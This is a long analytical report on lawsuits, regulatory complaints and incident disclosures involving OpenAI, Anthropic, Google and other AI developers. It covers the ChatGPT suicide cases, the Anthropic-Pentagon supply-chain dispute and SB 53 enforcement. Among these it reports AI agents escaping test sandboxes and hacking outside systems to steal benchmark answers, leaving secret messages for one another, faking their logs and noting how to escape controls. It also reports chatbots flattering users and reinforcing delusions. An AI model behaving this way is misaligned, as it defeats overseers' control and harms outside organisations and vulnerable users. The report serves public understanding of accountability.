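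The lawyers in both cases quote the sentence as though it described GPT-4o in general. It is a weak admission about the version that Adam used, but it may still help them because it shows that OpenAI could make the model more or less flattering and could reverse a change within days. It is more useful to the Carrier family, because Alice Carrier died on 2 July 2025, two months after OpenAI told the public that a chatbot could flatter its users too much. OpenAI can answer that it had fixed the problem by then, and her mother's lawyers argue that later updates kept making the model more personal.

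OpenAI published the post on crisis safeguards after all three injuries. It wrote that ChatGPT might, for example, point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but after many messages "it might eventually offer an answer that goes against our safeguards". The Raine lawyers argue that OpenAI either found this fault before releasing GPT-4o or learned of it in the following months, and kept selling the product anyway. The post gives no date for the discovery.

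Later in the same complaint, the lawyers call OpenAI's account of fading safeguards in the post "a distraction", arguing that Adam's chat logs show ChatGPT often gave no warning at all, even in a first exchange. If that is right, the fault OpenAI admitted is not the main one that harmed Adam. Lawyers may argue inconsistent theories at this stage, though a jury may be less willing to accept them. These lawyers will probably keep both theories until they have seen OpenAI's files.

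### The 2026 complaints

Alice Carrier was a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal. Her mother, Kristie, brings the same seven claims as the Raines. Kristie's lawyers give nearly the same account of the rushed release of GPT-4o, but they don't cite the GPT-5 scores. Their account of the testing relies on a *Financial Times* report of complaints from testers and on testimony from the 2026 trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, testified there that Altman had lied to her about a model's safety review.

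The lawyers in this complaint use OpenAI's publications differently. They quote the company's statements that it had been "increasingly cautious" about releasing models, and that it could monitor conversations and pass worrying ones to human reviewers or even the police. They then point out that Alice had expressed suicidal thoughts roughly 41 times and nobody stepped in. They also cite a California statute that bars developers from arguing in their defence that an AI "autonomously caused the harm".

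Michael Lines, who survived, is a 34-year-old Californian with bipolar disorder. During a manic episode he came to believe that he was Jesus Christ, and his lawyers quote replies in which ChatGPT encouraged the belief. His complaint adds a claim for "negligent undertaking". In general, a person who volunteers to protect others can be liable for doing it carelessly, even if they had no duty to begin. A claim of this kind could make a developer's descriptions of its safeguards the source of a duty, whereas in other claims they are only evidence.

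The Lines lawyers also cite a safety improvement as evidence against OpenAI. In October 2025 the company announced an update to ChatGPT that made it respond better to people in distress. On 30 October, when Lines asked to speak with God, ChatGPT declined to "impersonate a divine being". His lawyers argue that OpenAI therefore "had the tools" all along. The refusal is weak evidence for that claim. OpenAI's addendum describes an update to GPT-5's default model, while the complaint attributes the refusal to GPT-4o, and a safeguard that existed in October may not have existed in March. Even so, the argument may well reach a jury, because California's bar on evidence of later repairs does not cover strict-liability claims.

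OpenAI's defences have had little to do with its system cards. In its November 2025 answer to the Raine complaint, it denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. That defence, like most of the family's case, draws on the chat logs. In a federal lawsuit in Florida, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn. A system card is poor evidence against such a defence because a general failure rate does not show what one user was planning. OpenAI's statements about monitoring conversations would undermine the defence more, though the one the Carrier lawyers cite dates from four months after the shooting.

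Several of the families' cases are now before a San Francisco court. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* describes the families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. The allegations therefore remain unproven, as does the value as evidence of the documents the complaints quote.

### When the safety claim is the offence

In June 2026, Florida became the first American state to sue OpenAI, and British Columbia followed in September, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued in separate state courts. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that the eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages,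 and that many of the accusations resemble those the states had made against Meta, which settled in August.

The states argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win people's trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping users plan violence. They also accuse the company of lying, and the title of *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) suggests that this accusation is as central to the case as the harm. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, complained that "OpenAI claims ChatGPT is safe" while the chatbot harms people.

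This changes which documents put a developer at legal risk. In the Raine case, the lawyers mostly want admissions of fault from OpenAI. In a deception case, the state needs a reassuring statement that was misleading, and it would use a candid system card mainly to contradict that statement. A developer that fears this kind of lawsuit should therefore cut its promises first. If it cuts the tests from its system card but keeps the promises, a state can still use chat logs to contradict those promises.

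OpenAI told the states that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", but conceded that "no system can be perfect". It also pointed to ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features with tighter safeguards that it had launched in August 2026. Plaintiffs can use such announcements against the company, as the Raine lawyers had already done when they treated OpenAI's parental controls as too little and too late.

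Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports the states' claims about children alongside a further complaint about AI that acts by itself. A bereaved family can usually read a chatbot's replies, but outsiders have no such record of what an agent did inside a company's systems. The developer's own incident disclosures may therefore matter a good deal more for these accusations than in the suicide cases.

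### The cases without OpenAI's documents

The Raines would very likely have had a case even if OpenAI had published nothing. Their complaint rests mainly on the chat logs, in which Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. Much of the rest comes from former employees. Jan Leike, who had helped lead a safety team, wrote when he resigned that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and the engineer William Saunders described safety work that was "rushed and not very solid". The lawyers also cited press reports for the claim that OpenAI squeezed months of planned testing into a week, and for an employee's remark that the company planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch.

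The design claim needs little more evidence than this. To show that ChatGPT could refuse requests, the lawyers describe what happens when a user asks it for the full text of a copyrighted book, which anyone can check. The negligence and warning claims depend on what OpenAI knew, but OpenAI made its most specific admissions after Adam's death. Oddly, the lawyers' account of how OpenAI tested GPT-4o leaves out the 2024 system card, which had already mentioned emotional overreliance.

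The Model Spec was the disclosure that mattered most to the family's case. Without the published versions, the lawyers could have said that ChatGPT kept Adam talking, but they could hardly have alleged, before discovery, that OpenAI had rewritten its rules to produce that result. The GPT-5 scores mattered less. They provided the complaint's only measurement of GPT-4o's failures in testing, but the Carrier lawyers later brought the same seven claims and described GPT-4o's testing without using the scores.

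All this assumes the family can read the conversations. The Raines found them only by searching Adam's devices after he died, and their lawyers write that OpenAI's role would otherwise have "remained hidden forever". Parents who cannot unlock a phone or open an account would have to sue before they knew what the chatbot had written. For them, a published test of how the model answers suicidal users might be the best evidence they could get.

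## Risk warnings quoted by those who want a developer stopped

The families suing OpenAI mostly quote what it published about products their relatives had used. In three cases from 2026, lawyers quoted much broader statements, in which developers or their executives had warned that AI could cause a catastrophe or had promised to build it more slowly. A jury can't check a forecast of human extinction against chat logs, as it can a test score. The companies also have more at stake. In one case the government barred a developer's products from military systems, and in another the plaintiffs want a court to stop five companies from developing more advanced models.

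### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the Department of War (the Pentagon) on terms that prohibited using them for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept that wording. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a supply-chain risk.

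The term comes from a 2018 law on government purchasing. It covers the risk that someone "may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to spy on its users or disrupt how it works. The agency head must also find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Anthropic challenged the decision in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, and sued separately in California over a parallel designation under another law.

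Outsiders can file a "friend of the court" or amicus brief to support one side. Fifteen such briefs supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, from groups that included former judges, retired officers and employees of OpenAI and Google. The only one for the government came from the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank allied with President Trump. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer filed it on 23 April. According to astral100, a blog by an AI agent that runs on Claude, Thayer began with Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and Frankenstein, then cited these statements to show that Anthropic's products are dangerous:

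- a remark in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that the model "occasionally voices discomfort with the aspects of being a product"
- a figure from the same card, a "15-20 percent probability of being conscious under a variety of prompting conditions"
- Amodei's comment to the *New York Times* that he was open to the idea that Claude could be conscious
- Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance of an AI disaster
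- the escape of Mythos, then Anthropic's newest model, from the closed environment in which the company was testing it

According to the blog, Thayer quoted Anthropic accurately. But most of the quotations have little to do with sabotage, so they may be poor evidence for the point at issue.

The consciousness figure is the easiest to misread. The words "under a variety of prompting conditions" suggest that researchers asked Claude in several ways how likely it was to be conscious, and that it tended to answer 15 to 20 percent. If so, Anthropic has admitted only that Claude gives such answers about itself. The blog suggests that Anthropic could have reported the same information as "outputs consistent with phenomenal awareness in 15-20% of evaluation runs", but that is a different claim, since a model could answer "15 percent" in every run without once seeming conscious.

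Amodei's estimate has a different problem because it concerns AI in general. If a one-in-four chance of disaster makes Claude too dangerous for the Pentagon, it makes every rival's model too dangerous as well, and the Pentagon wanted more AI. The remark about discomfort is slightly more relevant, since a model that objects to its role might refuse an order, but the card reports only that the model voiced discomfort. The Mythos escape is the best evidence of the five because it is something a model did. Even so, Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported in April that the Trump administration was moving to deploy Mythos across the federal government while the Pentagon argued in court that the model's developer was a risk.

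AFPI's main argument did not depend on these quotations. In AFPI's announcement of the brief, *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, O'Neill (2026) argues that private companies should not dictate the terms of war, and doesn't mention system cards or forecasts. In August, Thayer (2026) added in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk "even without an intent to sabotage". This is a serious argument about who should control a weapon, and it would apply equally to a supplier that had never published a risk warning.

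Anthropic answered that it could not interfere with Claude once the Pentagon had installed it on classified systems. In a passage that astral100 quotes, the company said it would have "no technical means to disable, alter, or influence" the model. It added that the Pentagon could test each model before deploying it. Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had skipped required procedures and was punishing the company for its public views on AI safety.

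On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government, two to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Writing for the majority, Judge Gregory Katsas gave three main reasons: Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and a dispute had arisen over whether the contract allowed the Pentagon to use Claude in a military operation then under way. His summary of these reasons does not include Amodei's forecast or anything about consciousness.

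Katsas did use another kind of safety statement. He introduced the first reason with "As Anthropic admits", and quoted the company on how it trains Claude to follow a written constitution. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, had described "a set of normative principles, like balancing helpfulness against harm avoidance", and Amodei had described training that gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". Anthropic offered these descriptions as reassurance about misuse, but a general may read them as reasons the software might disobey. They also weaken Anthropic's best factual argument, because restrictions already in the model when the Pentagon installs it will work without further action by Anthropic.

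So Anthropic's descriptions of its safeguards seem to have hurt it more than its warnings did. The descriptions lost some context when they were quoted. Developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests, as OpenAI did with its rules on self-harm. Katsas's own example of a task that Anthropic has disabled is helping to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, which the Pentagon presumably didn't want Claude to do.

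A quieter company would probably have done no better if it had refused the same contract term. Government users had seen Claude decline tasks, and Hegseth could point to Anthropic's refusal. Katsas also rejected the retaliation claim, reasoning that the department acted because Anthropic refused the term, not because the company supports more regulation of AI. If that is right, a developer can warn the public as much as it likes and keep its contracts, as long as it agrees to their terms. Judge Rita Lin took a much less favourable view of the government's evidence in the California case. She set aside the parallel designation on 27 August and called the government's record "slim" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

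Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

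### A lawsuit to stop five developers

On 12 November 2026, four campaign groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. The groups are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They want an order barring the companies from further developing products like ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

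The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The law covers more than disputes between competitors, and plaintiffs often use it to enforce other rules. The groups argue that the companies' business practices create a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the health or comfort of the public, and that a court can order them to stop. The law is useful to campaigners who want an order more than money. It doesn't provide for damages, so nobody has to prove what a particular death or injury was worth. A private plaintiff must still have lost money or property. California's supreme court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting its own resources to counter the practice, so the groups will probably point to staff time they have spent on AI.

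Their lawyers make unusually heavy use of the other side's opinions. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, they recount what the companies have predicted and then write, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." The main quotations at the start of the complaint have different weaknesses:

| Speaker and year | Words in the complaint | Weakness as evidence |
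|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, 2014 | "summoning the demon" | Musk did not yet run an AI company |
| Sam Altman, 2015 | AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world" | Altman had not yet co-founded OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Harms that could "permanently destroy humanity" | Researchers wrote the paper to propose ways of preventing them |
| Dario Amodei, 2025 | A 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly" | The outcome is undefined and the estimate covers all AI |
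| Anthropic, 2026 | "the scale of harm that could result from a catastrophic AI-related incident" | Anthropic wrote it to warn investors |

The lawyers sometimes leave out relevant context. Citing a 2016 *New Yorker* profile, they write that Altman prepares for survival because of the risk of AI attacking us, but in the profile he mentioned AI as one of several possible disasters, along with an engineered virus and a nuclear war. They also write that the companies assign "terrifying and intolerably high odds" to extreme devastation, including everyone's death. The only percentage they quote in the opening pages is Amodei's, for things going "really, really badly", which could mean something short of extinction. astral100 also describes Amodei's figure as the chance that AI "destroys humanity".

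The last row of the table comes from a registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Anthropic had amended it two days before the groups sued. In the lawyers' paraphrase, Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite the risk of a catastrophic incident. This may be the most useful warning in the complaint. Courts usually prefer to let an activity continue and award damages if it hurts someone. A plaintiff who wants an injunction must show that money would not be an adequate remedy, and a warning that insurers might be unable to cover the loss supports that argument.

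### Whether a probability estimate is an admission

Amodei's 25 percent estimate can be an admission by Anthropic in the technical sense, because he was its chief executive when he gave it and was speaking about the company's field. This holds even though he was giving an opinion and had no direct knowledge of the future. Altman made his 2015 remarks before OpenAI existed, so unless the company later adopted them, they are evidence of what its chief executive once believed and probably not the company's own statements.

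An estimate like Amodei's 25 percent is good evidence that the speaker foresaw a danger and took it seriously, but much weaker evidence of how likely the danger is. OpenAI got its score of 73.5 percent for GPT-4o by counting answers, and another researcher could repeat the count. Amodei was giving a judgement about an event that has never happened, and another expert with the same information might say 2 percent or 60. On the blog, astral100 argues that safety researchers hear a percentage as a sign of honesty and care, while a lawyer hears a confession. I think the lawyer is partly right, because the speaker has admitted to believing there is a danger, but it is a mistake to treat that belief as a measurement.

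Even an exact probability of catastrophe would not show how much a court order would reduce the risk. Suppose p is the chance of a catastrophe if the five companies carry on, and q is the chance if a court stops them. The quotation is at best evidence for p, while the benefit of the order is p − q. If p is 25 percent and developers elsewhere would build the same systems a year later, q might be 24 percent. If the delay gave researchers time to solve the main safety problems, q might be 5 percent. These values of q are invented, but the case depends on which is closer to the truth, and none of the executives quoted in the complaint's opening pages estimated q.

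Anthropic has long argued that having careful developers at the frontier is safer than leaving it to others, which implies that the risk would be higher if Anthropic alone stopped. The groups that want developers stopped have partly dealt with this argument by suing five companies at once. But they have not sued any Chinese developer, and a California court could do little about one.

Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers have responded "not so fast" to the idea of suing before any disaster has struck. One difficulty is that Amodei's estimate, read literally, means that things will probably not go really badly. Judges have traditionally refused to stop an activity as a nuisance before it does harm unless the harm is highly likely, though they sometimes accept a lower likelihood if the harm would be grave. In 1981 the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close a chemical-waste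 landfill in Wilsonville and remove the waste, mainly because of what might happen later. But experts in that case had explained how the ground might sink and let the chemicals out. An executive's percentage includes no such explanation, so the groups will need experts of their own.

The groups' lawyers also cite past incidents. The complaint begins with OpenAI agents that escaped a test environment in July and hacked an outside platform, followed by an agent's unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. These incidents are a firmer basis for an order than a forecast because a judge can examine them and decide whether they are likely to happen again. But the natural order would be narrower than the one the groups want, such as a requirement for stronger containment during tests or for an outside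 inspector.

In September, Florida asked the judge in its case against OpenAI to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October want to stop it from developing self-improving AI unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. Florida's request seems easier to defend because a court can check whether outside oversight is taking place, whereas there is no agreed test for alignment with human values.

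### Answering for a risk one has announced

The groups reply, reasonably, that a company should answer for risks it says it is creating. Their lawyers write that no other industry may treat the development of its own unsafe products "as inevitable". A factory owner can't excuse poisoning a river by proving that a rival would have poisoned it anyway, so it is unclear why a developer could excuse a one-in-four chance of disaster by pointing to its competitors. The executives may also have benefited from their warnings, which presented them as serious people whom governments should consult, so it would be odd to dismiss the same warnings when others cite them.

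The weakness of the estimate also matters less because the possible loss is so large. If the loss is everyone's death, even a 1 percent chance would justify very expensive precautions, so a developer could not answer the argument by replacing 25 percent with 1 percent.

I find this a convincing argument for a heavy duty of care. It would justify asking Anthropic what it is doing about a danger it considers so large, and requiring it to prove its answer to someone independent. But it doesn't establish that a complete halt is the only adequate precaution, which the groups must show to get the order they want.

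The reply is also stronger if it applies to risks a company knows about, whether or not it has announced them. Otherwise two developers with the same technology would have different duties because one's chief executive had said more in public. Under the broader rule, an announcement is just an easy way to prove knowledge. A developer that stayed silent would owe the same duty, though plaintiffs might need discovery to prove what it knew.

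Meta is a defendant in this lawsuit alongside Anthropic, even though the complaint quotes only mild statements from Mark Zuckerberg, who acknowledges "many important concerns" and the need to keep humanity in control of superintelligence. The groups suing seem to have chosen the defendants for what they build. Saying nothing about risks might still help a company later. The incidents that the lawyers describe in their opening pages involve OpenAI and Anthropic, so without the quotations they would have less to say there about what Google, Meta and SpaceX knew.

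### Promises to slow down

The third case involves the opposite complaint. In September 2026, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of violating antitrust law by agreeing to coordinate efforts to slow down, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Two months later, the campaign groups sued all four for refusing to stop.

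American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If rival carmakers agreed to delay their new models, customers would get worse cars for longer, and the same reasoning applies to AI. A private plaintiff who wins can normally recover three times its losses and ask for an order ending the agreement. Such an order against AI developers would leave each one free to go as fast as it liked.

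A company's public pledge to slow down does not prove that it agreed with its rivals to do so. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that a plaintiff alleging such an agreement must point to more than parallel behaviour, because companies often have their own reasons for doing the same thing. The risk warnings help the defence here, because a chief executive who sincerely expects a one-in-four chance of disaster has an obvious reason to slow down alone. Four such executives could make similar pledges without any deal.

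The wording of a pledge matters a lot. A company that says "We will delay our next model by two months" is announcing a decision it can make for itself. "We will delay ours if you delay yours" looks like an offer, and a rival could complete the agreement by publicly accepting it. But a worried developer has more reason to make the second kind of pledge, because slowing down alone may hand the lead to somebody less careful.

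Someone who quotes a pledge as evidence of an antitrust conspiracy may leave out its purpose, and the companies may not be able to defend it by explaining that they meant to protect the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding among themselves and argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, reasoning that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI developers could try to distinguish their case, for example by arguing that companies may often agree on technical safety standards if the standards aren't a cover for limiting output. An agreement on how to test a model is therefore much easier to defend than one on when to release it.

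Of the three cases, this is the only one in which a silent rival would clearly have been safer. CBS News names four companies, and Meta is not one of them. It would be hard to claim that a developer had agreed to slow down if it had never discussed doing so. The plaintiff's best reply is that the companies could have acted lawfully on their fears. Each could have slowed down on its own, and they could have jointly asked Congress for a law that slowed everyone, since antitrust law generally protects joint lobbying even when the resulting law would restrict competition.

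## Watchdogs and regulators who act on what developers report

A campaign group that thinks a developer has broken a promise can complain to a regulator instead of suing, and it need not show that it has lost money or that anyone has been hurt. The group checks the promise, such as a rule in the developer's safety framework, against the next system card or incident disclosure. If they don't match, it sends both documents to an official who can demand more information. This costs little because the documents are free, but it works only on faults the developer has written down, so a developer that broke a rule and left the subject out of its system card would be hard to catch.

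On 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research group in Washington, filed an early complaint based on a system card. It asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, to investigate OpenAI and halt further commercial releases of its GPT models. Much of the evidence came from the GPT-4 system card, in which OpenAI had warned that the model could repeat harmful stereotypes and help people produce disinformation. The group judged OpenAI mainly against the FTC's own guidance, which called for AI to be transparent, fair and empirically sound.

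The group argued, in effect, that OpenAI had described the dangers and released the model anyway. This was a weak charge of deception, since a company that publishes its product's faults isn't obviously hiding them. It worked better as a charge of unfairness, because the FTC can act against a practice that causes substantial harm consumers can't reasonably avoid, unless the benefits outweigh the harm. The FTC was investigating OpenAI by July 2023, but many of its questions were about data security and false statements about real people, and it is unclear how much the complaint contributed to the investigation.

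### GPT-5.3-Codex and the Preparedness Framework

SB 53 gave watchdogs a better standard to apply. Since January 2026, a large developer that breaks its own safety framework has also broken California law, so a complaint no longer has to rely on a commitment made elsewhere.

The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, tried this within weeks. On 5 February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the framework requires special safeguards at that level in case the model itself misbehaves, for example by acting deceptively or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

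OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance". It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's system card.

That timing is the weakest part of the reply. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes its reasons, but here the developer published its explanation at the same time as the model that needed it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, read the documents and didn't think the original wording was ambiguous.

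Even on OpenAI's reading, somebody has to decide whether the model was autonomous. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the rankings for completing tasks alone. The introduction to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) also does little for the company's case, because it promotes the model for "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". OpenAI can answer that, as the same introduction explains, a user can steer the model during those tasks. A long task under supervision isn't quite the same as long-range autonomy, but a regulator could reasonably ask how OpenAI distinguishes the two.

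The California attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. According to the law firm O'Melveny, SB 53 allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. In August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, still thought it "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reported.

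Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because a developer writes its own plan and only has to follow it and be honest about it. This is a fair criticism of OpenAI if the allegation is true, but a developer could easily avoid the next complaint by writing a plan with fewer firm rules.

### Who disclosed the agent incidents

The Midas Project's complaint concerned a missing precaution. By the summer of 2026, regulators had actual intrusions to investigate.

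On 16 July Hugging Face, the public model library, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but didn't name a culprit. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible. They had been taking a test of hacking ability and had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers. A week later OpenAI added that the models had used four accounts on four other services.

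OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally, but also that Hugging Face was already containing the attack when the two companies made contact. According to a group of state attorneys general, OpenAI worked out that its models were responsible only after Hugging Face had gone to the FBI. If they are right, OpenAI's post was less a voluntary disclosure than a response to an investigation already under way.

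Anthropic began checking its own records because of OpenAI's post. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. The company began the search on 23 July, found the incidents by the next day, told the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing, then listed how its own incidents differed, first that it had found them itself.

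Meta disclosed similar incidents within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Google took longer to disclose its own. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google's Gemini model broke into three companies in May during a test conducted by Irregular, an outside evaluation firm. Irregular says it told the developers concerned in late July. Google contacted the affected companies but did not publicly confirm the incidents until 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had found out about them. Google had felt that the incidents "did not require public disclosure", according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

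OpenAI was also slow with another incident. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) gives the dates. An OpenAI model entered Australian government systems, including a website for health statistics, on 18 June. OpenAI discovered this in mid-August but didn't tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed a public inbox. Australian officials then took five days to tell their cybersecurity agency and another week to contact OpenAI.

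| Developer and victim | Intrusion | How it became known | Developer's delay after learning of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face announced the attack and OpenAI later identified its models | Disputed |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | Anthropic published an account | Six days |
| Google, three companies | May | The *Wall Street Journal* reported it | About seven weeks |
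| OpenAI, Australian government | 18 June | OpenAI emailed the affected agency | About four weeks |
| OpenAI, a German website | May | Reuters reported it | Unknown |

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating first, and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. In July it had shared preliminary findings about the Hugging Face attack, and hostile officials were quoting them within two weeks. Poor organisation seems at least as likely to explain the delay as caution learned from that experience, because a company following a careful legal strategy would probably not have notified a foreign government through a public inbox.

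### Fifteen attorneys general and OpenAI's own words

In a letter of 3 August on the letterhead of the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), 15 state attorneys general told Altman to preserve 11 categories of records in case of a lawsuit. Three of the categories use OpenAI's own wording. One covers every case in which a model used "publicly exposed credentials at the account-level" on another service, and the quoted phrase comes from the update that OpenAI had posted six days earlier.

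Using OpenAI's own words lets the states get past the catch-22 over internal records that Cen and colleagues described. OpenAI had told the attorneys general that these cases existed, and it can't easily object that its own description of them is too vague to follow.

They also demanded, again quoting the company, that OpenAI stop all internal tests that prompt its models "to pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths" until it could show that it could run them safely. The demand is understandable after a test that harmed an outside company. But OpenAI runs such tests to find out how dangerous a model is, so a long halt would leave everyone, including the states, less informed.

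Much of the letter relied on sources other than OpenAI's own disclosures. To argue that the company was "on notice" of the danger, the attorneys general cited Reuters, which had reported that an agent left notes on how to escape OpenAI's controls and that earlier tests had found disconnected monitoring systems. The figure of more than 17,000 "attacker actions" came from Hugging Face. If OpenAI had published nothing, its opponents would still have had these sources, though they might have needed longer to link the attack to the company. Six of the eight states that sued OpenAI in October had signed the letter.

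### Below California's threshold

The state said SB 53 did not require a report on the Hugging Face attack. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives such reports, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold".

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why that reading was plausible. SB 53 lists four kinds of reportable incident, and three require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to produce it and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the law as excluding the kind of test that OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers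 only tests designed to produce deception. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, and apparently not to see whether models would deceive the company.

When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, they couldn't tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an investigation that OpenAI had allowed. According to Mission Local, the investigation found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. The evidence of deception was therefore much stronger by the end of August than when Snow spoke. He may still have been right, because a greater risk of catastrophe is hard to prove from a theft of test answers. But the rule is strange, because it requires a developer to report an incident only if certain facts are true, and outsiders often need the report to discover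 those facts.

OpenAI's voluntary post gave the public far more information than a compulsory report would have. Arnold and Llerena note that mandatory reporting laws require little more than a date and a brief summary, and the public can't see the reports.

Although OpenAI was below the threshold, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of the attack. Members of Congress demanded records, with little success.

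In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for break-ins and similar incidents during training and testing. One expert quoted in the article suspected that the cost would hold back smaller competitors. OpenAI had already taken the blame for its own incidents, and it may also have wanted a rule that would make its rivals look for theirs.

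### The EU asks for more

The EU's AI Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), although it may not have had to. The Act's definition of a serious incident refers to harms such as death, serious property damage and disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission's guidance adds cybersecurity breaches, but it isn't binding.

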